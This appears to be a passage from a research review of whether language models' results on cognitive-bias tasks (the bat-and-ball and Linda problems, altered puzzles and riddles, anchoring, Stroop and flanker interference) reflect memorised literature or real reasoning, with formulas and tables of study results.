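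These figures are rough, because an item failed if any one of three language-model judges objected to it, and the judges agreed only moderately with human raters. In one failure, o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, chose the lily-pad puzzle, wrongly said it was not part of the cognitive reflection test, and chose it again when asked to replace it. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the original questions when asked. The models did not use this knowledge to check their own work.

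### Linda and the conjunction fallacy

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem raises the same question for probability judgements. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

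- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

People tend to choose the second option, but it cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If *T* means that Linda is a bank teller and *F* that she is active in the feminist movement, then

P(*T* and *F*) = P(*T*) × P(*F* | *T*) ≤ P(*T*).

If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and a 60% chance that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller, the chance that she is both is only 3%. Rating the combination as more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

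GPT-3 committed the conjunction fallacy when Binz and Schulz gave it the original problem. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a new version, which Suri and colleagues wrote to avoid matching the training text, about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in a café. In explaining its choice, GPT-3.5 apparently reasoned that the woman had not confirmed that she was interested in reading, and it did not use the conjunction rule. A model can therefore pick an option for reasons unrelated to the logic the problem is supposed to test.

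Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested whether models depend on the familiar details of such problems. They define a model as having a token bias if changing words that do not affect the logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on pairs of problems that differed only in such words.

To analyse the results, they counted the pairs in which the model solved only the original problem (*n*₁₂) and those in which it solved only the changed one (*n*₂₁). If the change makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. The test statistic is

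*z* = (*n*₂₁ − *n*₁₂) / √(*n*₂₁ + *n*₁₂).

Suppose a model solves 60 problems only in the original version and 30 only in the changed one. Then *z* = −30/√90 ≈ −3.2, a result that would be very unlikely if the change had no effect.

The most direct evidence about memory comes from changing Linda's name. The researchers showed the models a worked example before each new conjunction problem, either the Linda problem or the same problem about someone called Bob. All the models did worse after the Bob example, so the name "Linda" evidently helped them recognise what kind of problem they were facing. However, the test problems were new, so the models were applying something they had learned about the Linda problem rather than reciting an answer.

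The other changes are weaker evidence about recall. The models made fewer errors when the added detail was unrelated to the description, for example when a man devoted to preserving his cultural heritage "learns to play the ukulele" instead of joining a cultural organisation. They made more errors when the problem was about Taylor Swift than when it was about "Lauren". Jiang and colleagues treat both results as evidence against genuine reasoning, since a perfect reasoner would ignore such details. But the standard explanation of the fallacy is that people commit it because the extra detail fits the description, so a model that used the same strategy should also make fewer errors when the detail does not fit.

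### Making the familiar answer wrong

New names and numbers leave the correct method the same. A stronger test changes the puzzle so that the familiar answer becomes wrong:

Together, a bat and a ball cost £1.10. The price of the bat is £1.00. What is the price of the ball?

The ball now costs 10p, which was the intuitive wrong answer to the original puzzle. A model that recites the original answer will give 5p. The table compares this altered puzzle with the original and with a version that changes only the numbers.

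| How the model answers | Original: £1.10 in total, bat costs £1.00 more | New numbers: £2.00 in total, bat costs 40p more | Altered: £1.10 in total, bat costs £1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the prices from what the question says | 5p | 80p | 10p |
| Recites the famous answer | 5p | 5p | 5p |
| Subtracts and halves out of habit | 5p | 80p | 5p |
| Always subtracts | 10p | £1.60 | 10p |

Only the altered puzzle distinguishes a model that works out the prices from one that recites the answer or applies the learned trick. Suppose a model that works out the prices answers 10p 95% of the time, and a model that recites gives that answer 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an answer of 10p then multiplies by 19 the odds that the model worked out the prices rather than recited.

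Researchers need to use both versions, as the last row shows. A model that always subtracts, as GPT-3 may have done, gets the altered puzzle right without understanding it but gets the original wrong.

The altered puzzle also has two limits as a test. A model that answers wrongly may have detected the change, treated it as a mistake and answered the question it inferred the user meant to ask. A right answer shows that the model's memory did not override the question as written, but it does not show that the model would have solved the original without having seen it before.

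### How recent models do on altered puzzles

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious. They also reworded 64 of the edited puzzles, keeping the easy logic but changing the story and vocabulary. If a model fails the edited puzzle but solves the reworded one, it can do the reasoning, and the resemblance to the famous puzzle probably misled it.

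| Model | Original (97 puzzles) | Edited (97) | Edited (64) | Edited and reworded (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones, including the models trained to reason at length before answering. Those are all the models in the table except GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran without its reasoning mode. Every model also did better when the easy puzzle no longer looked like the famous one, though for o3 the difference was only about three puzzles.

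The way the researchers chose the puzzles probably exaggerates both effects. Their instructions were to keep an edit only if large models still gave the old solution or answer. They kept a rewording only if the model that wrote it could solve it. The table therefore overstates how often an arbitrary edit would fool these models.

The models' explanations are better evidence of recall than their scores. Four people read the answers and looked for material carried over from the original puzzle. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 answers, and 22 of these were wrong answers that gave almost exactly the original solution. One example is an edited Linda problem, which states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The second option is certain, but o1 identified the Linda problem, explained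 the conjunction fallacy and answered that she was more likely to be a bank teller.

Longer reasoning can even lead a model to give the familiar puzzle's answer after it has identified the change. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and answered with the usual Fibonacci growth.

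Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same weakness with 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. The best of the eleven models they tested were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the variants. Prompts that guided the models' reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

In the most recent study, *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

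| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models had almost the same overall scores, but people found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, while models found them harder. The models' errors are therefore not simply the result of confusing questions. In about 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models responded as if the trick were still there.

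Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorisation directly, by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if the models were retrieving the answer to the original. General ability cannot easily explain it, since a more able model should do better on both versions.

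All nine models ran without extended reasoning, so the averages do not show their best performance. The models also differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the riddles right and usually took the altered ones literally, whereas each of the other models looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered ones. In the 2025 results, o3's accuracy also fell much less than that of earlier models when the puzzles changed. So the weakness is shrinking in the best models, and developers have since released stronger ones.

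High scores on these puzzles will become less informative, however, because the altered versions and their answers are now published too, and later models can learn them. Researchers will need to keep writing new alterations, mix them with the unaltered puzzles, and give credit only when a model solves both versions of a puzzle. Otherwise, a model that has learned to treat famous puzzles as altered could pass by always giving the literal answer.

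## Is anchoring in models copied from the literature?

Unlike a cognitive-reflection puzzle, an anchoring experiment has no famous answer for a model to recite. Its published result is a difference between two groups of people. In Tversky and Kahneman's original version, participants watched a wheel of numbers stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, called the anchor, and then estimated the percentage. According to *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, the median estimate was 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65.

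To copy this result, a model would have to shift its own estimates by about as much as people do. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced the usual way of measuring the shift. They asked one group of people for estimates without an anchor, and set the low and high anchors for other participants at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The anchoring index is

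(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose the anchors for a question about a number of days are 15 and 49, and the median estimates are 22 and 36. The index is (36 − 22)/(49 − 15) = 14/34 = 0.41. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. The wheel experiment gives 20/55 = 0.36, and Bose uses 0.49 as the human benchmark.

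### Known facts and invented quantities

gpt-oss-120B came nowhere near the human figure in Bose's experiment. On general-knowledge questions its median index was 0.000, with every persona and whether or not the prompt named the paradigm. On invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Naming the paradigm raised the index slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01 without a persona.

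These are medians over questions, so the zero does not rule out an effect on a minority of them. Bose chose the median because, on 3% to 4% of the invented items, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

Recall of the textbook result predicts neither number. A model that reproduced the published effect should have an index of about 0.49 on general-knowledge questions and a smaller one on invented quantities, where the familiar content is missing. A script for anchoring experiments could produce a large effect on invented quantities, but it should also produce one on general knowledge, especially when the prompt says the study is about anchoring. For a script to explain both numbers, the model would have to follow it only when it has no answer of its own.

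The model had probably learned the answers to the general-knowledge questions, so it could answer them without relying on the anchor. In this paradigm, memorised facts can therefore hide an anchoring effect rather than produce one.

A comparison with other biases also counts against copying. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 business scenarios from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Only anchoring went in the human direction. Four of the other biases, including framing and loss aversion, leaned the opposite way in all seven models. Textbooks describe those biases too, so models that generally repeated published results would have shown them as well. With so few scenarios per bias, however, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing.

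### Bias, or reasonable use of the only number available?

Relying on the anchor may be sensible when the quantity is invented, and Bose gives this explanation as much weight as bias. Someone asked whether a sack of an unknown grain costs more or less than $40 might well guess about $40, because people seldom ask that question using a price that is far off.

The same reading explains the zero on known facts. Suppose that the model's own estimate has a typical error of *s*, and that it treats the anchor as an estimate from a source with a typical error of *r*. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate combination is a weighted average in which the anchor has the weight

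*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *r*²).

Raising the anchor by 10 raises the combined estimate by 10*w*, so *w* is the anchoring index. If *r* = 10 days, a model that knows the answer to within a day (*s* = 1) has an index of 0.01, one with *s* = 10 has 0.50, and one with *s* = 50 has 0.96. A single sensible rule could therefore produce both of Bose's results, as well as a figure like the human one for people with partial knowledge.

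Under the rule, people's answers in the wheel experiment are still biased, because a random number carries no information about the United Nations and should be given zero weight. Whether anchoring is a bias therefore depends on where the number comes from, which varies across experiments on models. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the answers of stronger GPT models shifted consistently with the hints they received. Only 11 of 162 differences between high-hint and low-hint answers went in the opposite direction to the hints. But some of the hints were expert opinions, which a careful respondent ought to take into account.

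### A test with graded familiarity

Bose's two sets of questions cover only the extremes, where the model either knows the answer or knows nothing. To distinguish bias from reasonable use, Bose proposes adding items of graded familiarity, but had not yet run them. Such a test could go as follows:

1. Collect questions that range from well-known facts, through quantities the model knows roughly, to invented ones.
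2. Ask each question many times without an anchor, and use the spread of the answers as an estimate of *s*.
3. Ask it again with high and low anchors, describing the number as a reliable figure in some prompts and as a random draw in others.
4. Compare the index on each question with the weight that the model's own uncertainty would justify.

The third step is necessary because a biased model would probably also rely more on the anchor when it knows less. The explanations differ most on partly familiar questions with a random anchor.

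| Explanation | Well-known facts | Partly familiar quantities | Invented quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the published effect | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Lower |
| Reasonable use, reliable figure | Near 0 | Rises with uncertainty | Near 1 |
| Reasonable use, random number | Near 0 | Near 0 | No clear prediction |
| Bias, random number | Near 0 | Clearly above 0 | Probably high |

There is no clear prediction when a model is given a random number and asked to estimate an invented quantity, because it has to answer and has no information that would favour a different number.

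The second step measures the model's confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, while unconfident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This fits the weighting rule, in which *s* stands for the model's own uncertainty. Researchers should therefore sort the questions by confidence rather than accuracy.

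Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared anchors with different stated sources on recent models, but did not grade the questions by familiarity. For each of 50 factual questions, the anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same numbers either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. The anchoring index uses logarithms of the estimates and anchors so that questions with large and small answers count equally.

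| Model | Random number (95% interval) | Reliable source (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
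| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random numbers and moved their answers almost halfway towards the reliable ones, as expected if they were using the numbers reasonably. The intervals for the last two models are too wide to support any conclusion.

In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol could already give the true value in 80% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 70%. This can't be the whole reason the models ignored the random numbers, because the same numbers shifted their answers to the same questions when the source was reliable. But a random number followed by a higher-or-lower question is also the textbook set-up for an anchoring experiment, and a model that recognised it might ignore the number because its training data described anchoring as a mistake.

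Claude Sonnet 5.5's index of 0.49 for the reliable source happens to equal Bose's human benchmark, but its result for random numbers makes it unlikely that the model replicates human anchoring almost perfectly or that it memorised the figure. A researcher who had run only the reliable-source version might have drawn either conclusion.

### New questions and longer reasoning

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tried to exclude recall with 100 new questions. People wrote a few examples, and the model DeepSeek-R1 generated more in the same style. The researchers removed questions that models were likely to know, looked up the true values and gave DeepSeek-R1 feedback for further rounds of generation. The questions include how much water the world's avocado farms use in a year (6.9 billion cubic metres) and how much the Eiffel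 Tower shrinks in winter.

Sixty of the questions followed the classic procedure of first asking the model whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. The other forty came after an irrelevant statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." The researchers asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For the questions with an irrelevant number, the change in answers had to be statistically significant and more than 20% on average.

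| Model | Higher-or-lower questions | Irrelevant numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Across all eleven models, the share ranged from 22% to 61%. Neither measure accounts for direction, so a model whose answers moved away from the anchor would also count as anchored.

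The questions were new, so the models could not have recalled published anchoring results for them, but they could still have recognised the higher-or-lower procedure and followed a script. The researchers had also selected unfamiliar questions, where it is reasonable to use the anchor as a clue. The irrelevant numbers from a slot machine are better evidence of bias because they carry no information about the answer. They affected the stronger models much less often than the smallest ones, one of which changed its answers on 67.5% of these questions.

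The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, and Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning can reduce anchoring, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-R1's rate was only about two percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. When the researchers told two small models to set out their own criteria before answering, the rate fell from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

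Kraishan compared different amounts of reasoning within the same model, which is a fairer test, and found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring. However, the range was limited, as Claude Haiku 4.5 used only about 620 reasoning tokens on average even when it could use 8,192. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

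### Tracing the anchor through the network

Researchers have also looked for the anchor's influence inside models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer it has a set of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Causal tracing identifies the activations that matter by damaging the input and then repairing one activation at a time. Huang and colleagues used it on ten questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had shown anchoring. For each question, they ran the model in three ways:

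1. They ran it normally and recorded the activations.
2. They added random noise to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. This changed the probabilities of the model's answers.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one recorded activation, for one token in one layer.

If the repair moves the probabilities back towards those of the normal run, the answer depended on that activation. Suppose that the noise moves the probabilities a distance of 0.8 from the normal run, and that the repair reduces the distance to 0.3. The activation then accounts for 0.5. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

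The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network, and no more than the question's subject did. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect. Alternatively, later layers may already have copied the anchor's information to other positions in the text, so that repairing it at its original position no longer helped.

This result shows that the wording of the prompt affects the answer, but not why. A model following a script would also have to read the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower". To test for recall, researchers would need to compare the model's answers to these questions with its answers to famous ones, or to questions on which it shows no anchoring.

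Owusu and colleagues traced the connections between the model's components. They took 100 questions from a public collection of human anchoring studies and gave each nine possible answers, including the true value and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. In the control version, a string of Xs of the same token length replaced the number.

Two Qwen and two Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all shifted their answers towards the anchors. Adding the shifts for the low and high anchors gives a figure roughly comparable to the anchoring index. It is 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version, but only 0.08 and 0.09 for the Llama models. Since the anchor came from a slot machine, these shifts look more like bias than reasonable use of it. But the anchor was also one of the possible answers, so the models may have favoured that option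 because it repeated a number from the prompt.

To find the pathways responsible, the researchers measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and for the anchor. They then ran the control prompt but replaced all activity outside a chosen set of pathways with activity from the anchored prompt. Suppose the gap is 4 with the control prompt and 1 with the anchored prompt. If the mixed run has a gap of 3.7, the chosen pathways account for (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 90% of the anchor's influence.

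Each model processed high and low anchors through much the same pathways. About two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections chosen for one anchor worked almost as well for the other. The most important connections were in the early layers of the Llama models but in the middle and late layers of the Qwen models, so anchoring is not an early-layer effect in general.

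The shared pathways suggest that a number in the prompt shifts the answer towards it through a common process, rather than through a separate stored result for each question. But a memorised rule such as "estimates move towards the first number" could use shared pathways too. The questions also came from published studies, so some may have been in the models' training data.

The study provides clearer evidence about demand characteristics. Two of the four models had not been instruction-tuned but still showed anchoring. The effect therefore doesn't require instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model might learn to give researchers what they want.

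### Do models and people anchor for the same reason?

Psychologists do not agree on why people anchor. The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems acceptable. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) explain that people therefore stop at the nearest edge of a wide range of acceptable values. If anything from 20 to 40 days seems acceptable, a person who starts at 15 stops at 20, and a person who starts at 49 stops at 40. Their estimates differ by 20 days and their anchors by 34, so the index is 20/34 = 0.59.

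Insufficient adjustment would also fit Bose's two extremes. A model that knows the answer accepts only one value, so its index is 0. If it knows nothing, it accepts almost any anchor without adjusting it, and its index is close to 1. Insufficient adjustment fits the rejected anchors less well, because a model that adjusted step by step from a tiny number would be unlikely to end up many orders of magnitude above it.

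If anchoring happens because people adjust too little from the anchor, giving them less time should keep their estimates closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 people that did not find this effect. The nearest counterpart to time in a model is the length of its reasoning, and in Kraishan's experiment that made no difference either. Both results are evidence against gradual adjustment, but they don't show that people and models share some other process.

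The main alternative is selective retrieval, in which considering whether the answer might equal the anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits the anchor, and people then base their estimate on that knowledge. Huang and colleagues see a partial parallel in the influence of the words "higher" and "lower" on Llama 3.1 8B. But selective retrieval can't explain the index of almost 1 on invented quantities, because a model has no knowledge of them to retrieve. Later experiments with people have also contradicted this account.

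A third explanation is that human anchoring is a sensible compromise. *Pause before action* describes a model by Lieder and colleagues in which people consider a series of small changes to their estimate and are more likely to accept those that make it more plausible. Each step takes time, so it can be reasonable to stop early. This resembles the reasonable-use reading of the language models' behaviour, except that people in Lieder's account stop early to save effort, whereas a language model using the weighting rule relies on the anchor as evidence.

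Recent models differ most clearly from people in how they respond to random numbers. The wheel moved people's estimates by about a third of the distance between the anchors, while random numbers had almost no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. In at least these two models, anchoring is probably not the same effect as in people. The small Qwen models are more like people, since the slot machine also moved their estimates.

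Changing the anchor's units could test the similarity further. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* cites a finding that people give higher estimates after the anchor "7,300 m" than after the equivalent "7.3 km". A model that uses the anchor as information should give the same estimate after both, while a model influenced by the digits should give a higher one after "7,300 m", as people do.

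## Do Stroop-like effects in models come from the textbook?

People doing the Stroop task are slower to name a word's ink colour when the word names a different colour, but they make few mistakes. The flanker task produces a similar pattern. Participants respond to the middle letter in a row, and the letters on either side (the flankers) call for the same response or the opposite one.

Unlike anchoring, Stroop-like effects in people are mainly differences in response time. Language models have no comparable response time, so researchers look for interference in their errors and in the probabilities they assign to answers. This gives researchers a new way to test for recall, because a model that copied the human result would make few errors.

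### What can replace reaction time?

Psychologists usually measure interference in people by subtracting the average response time on matching trials from the average on conflicting trials, counting only correct answers. *The effects of binge drinking on attention in young adults* uses both this measure and the difference in the number of correct answers.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, replace response time with accuracy and the probability that a model gives to the right answer. The probability can reveal interference that accuracy misses. If a model gives the right colour a probability of 0.99 on a matching trial and 0.70 on a conflicting one, its most likely answer is correct both times, but the log-probability falls from −0.01 to −0.36. However, the model may just be less sure which colour the question is about, so a lower probability is not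 quite the same as a slower response.

Asking the model how long it took would not help. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is, and it keeps no record of the time. The number it gives could come from its training text, which contains many tables of human reaction times, with longer times for conflicting trials. The reported times could therefore show a clear Stroop effect even if the conflict had no influence on the model.

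For models that reason in writing, the length of the reasoning is a closer counterpart to response time. In the flanker task, de Langis and colleagues found that the reasoning was equally long on matching and conflicting trials, so by this measure the models did not show the slowdown that people show on conflicting trials.

### The Stroop effect in 54 models

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the Stroop task, a written label states the ink colour, and the model has to report the label and ignore the colour word. The models received the same trial sequences as people in an earlier study, but without time pressure.

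| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and colour match | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Answers with the word itself when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Conflict lowered accuracy by 37.1 percentage points in the models and 5.1 in people. In about 84% of their errors on conflicting trials, the models gave the word itself, so most of these errors were not random. The high score on matching trials is not very informative, because a model that always read out the word would get all of those right.

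The human effect is usually explained by people having had much more practice at reading words than at naming colours. That explanation does not apply to the text version, because the colour is also a written word. The models may have difficulty choosing which of two words to report. People might find that choice harder or easier than the original task, but Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text version.

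### Would a model copying the textbook make so many mistakes?

A model that accurately reproduced the published result would lose about five percentage points of accuracy when the word and the colour conflict. The models lost seven times as much on average, so their errors are not an accurate copy of the human data.

However, an inaccurate copy could also produce too large an effect. A model might have learned only that the word interferes, and so give the word far too often. For example, when Bose named the conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the group more than twice as often as people do.

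The argument from effect size is even weaker for larger models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the effect of conflict was only 4.3 points greater than in people (95% interval −3.1 to 14.2), and the models gave the word 8.9 points more often. Only three of the nine showed more interference than people. Larger models may come closer to the human figure because they follow the instruction better, but they also tend to know more psychology, which would help them imitate the human result. Effect size is therefore least informative for the models most likely to know the textbook result.

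Other tasks in *CogBattery* are better evidence that the models were not acting as human participants. People are well known to hold only a few digits in mind, but the models correctly repeated 75.0% of nine-digit sequences, compared with 32.7% for people. In a test of memory for word lists, the models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt, while people recalled 7.2. Models imitating people should have forgotten more. The models could still have imitated people only in the Stroop task, but it is not clear why they would.

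*AI fails classic attention test*, a June 2026 news release from PNAS Nexus, describes experiments in which Suketu Patel and colleagues showed models images of coloured words in lists of different lengths. When the words and colours conflicted, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% with five words to 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy remained stable up to twenty words but was 24% with forty. People stay accurate on long lists, so copying the textbook result would not explain these drops. Some of the errors may come from the models losing their place in the image, which would not be a Stroop effect.

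In one conversation, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, without any instructions. It identified the Stroop task and began to list the words with their colours, but got only seven right. Recognising the task was evidently not enough to do it well, but ten words are too few to tell whether recognition contributed to the mistakes.

These models are now old, but the release reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. TechRadar adds that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could do the task without errors by writing and running code. A perfect score obtained this way does not measure interference, because the program never has to ignore the word.

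### When "doctor" means "forest"

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) kept the conflict but replaced the colours with new definitions of familiar words. In one item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete a sentence with a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. The correct completion is "forest", which competes with "hospital", a word that fits the usual meaning.

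For each prompt, Wang calculated the model's preference for the correct word:

*S* = log P(correct word) − log P(competing word).

The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong link to hospitals, such as "class", and leaves everything else unchanged. Interference is the difference between the two:

interference = average *S* with neutral words − *S* with the familiar word.

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, *S* averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. The model still strongly preferred "forest". This result is closer to the human Stroop effect than the errors in *CogBattery* are, because the conflict weakens the model's preference for the right answer without causing an error.

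Wang tested 11 models on four types of definition. An interference of 3.97 means that the familiar meaning typically reduces the odds in favour of the correct word by a factor of about 53 (e^3.97, because the logarithms are natural).

| Type of new meaning | Example | Interference | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" | 3.97 | 53 |
| Another sense of the word | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 14 |
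| Technical | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 13 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 3 |

These items adapt the Stroop task to new content. A familiar response still competes with the one the instructions require, but no textbook reports what people do when "doctor" means "forest", and the prompts do not mention colours, participants or an experiment. A model could have learned the general rule that familiar meanings interfere, but to follow it here, it would have to slightly adjust the probability of a word it usually would not choose.

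The pattern across items also looks like real competition. Wang found more interference on items where the model more strongly preferred the competing word when there was no new definition, except when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one. Opposites are the closest to the classic Stroop task, so we might expect a model following a Stroop script to show the largest effect on them, but the effect was the smallest. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the prompts for opposites asked for a synonym and the others asked for a related word.

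After accounting for size and other differences, Wang found less interference in instruction-tuned models than in models without that training. This counts against the idea that models produce the effect to please the researcher. But without human data for the same items, we cannot tell whether people's interference would vary in the same way.

Wang also investigated where the conflict arises inside five small models, using only the opposites. As in the causal work on anchoring, Wang copied activations from one run of the model into another. The activations came from the control prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning and the later mention of the defined word. Copying all three restored between 92% and 106% of the preference that the conflict had removed.

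Wang then replaced the activation for the new meaning with one from a different item. Recovery fell in every case, even though the competing word still became less likely. The model therefore has to keep the new meaning linked to the right word as well as suppress the familiar answer.

### Letters on either side

De Langis and colleagues first released their flanker results in April 2025. They tested six models with thirty versions of the prompt. In the row B B C B B, the model has to respond to the middle letter, C, while the flanking Bs call for the other response. When the flankers conflicted with the middle letter, the models were right 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for people.

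| Model | Matching | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 47.1% |
| The same model, trained to reason | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7% | 63.8% |
| The same model, with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% |

Reasoning removed most of the flanker effect. If the models had been acting out the effect, reasoning should have given them more opportunity to recognise the task and produce the expected result. The simplest explanation is that the models without reasoning were trying to answer correctly and failing.

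However, the models may have failed because they had trouble locating the middle letter, rather than because the flankers competed for the response. A model can answer correctly without finding the middle letter when all the letters call for the same response, but when they conflict, a model that is bad at locating it will make mistakes even if it can ignore the others. The probability of the right answer fell even on conflicting trials that the models got right, which fits either explanation.

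*CogBattery* used arrows and found a smaller difference. Conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. But among the 18 models that did better than chance on matching trials, the increase was 31.9 points greater than in people. The overall average therefore understates the effect because it includes many models that could not do the task.

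### Words in pictures

Because vision-language models process images as well as text, they can take a Stroop task with real colours. Wang, Li and colleagues (May 2025) tested 47 of these models on 4,410 tasks in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*. The tasks included Stroop tasks, flanker tasks and everyday conflicts, such as a photograph of a tennis racket labelled "skateboard".

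Average accuracy fell from 85.2% when the cues matched to 56.7% when they conflicted. In harder versions with a second conflict, it fell from 63.4% to 29.7%. The labelled photographs are new content, and mismatched labels on objects reduced accuracy by 20 to 24 percentage points, so the effect is not limited to the colour words in textbooks.

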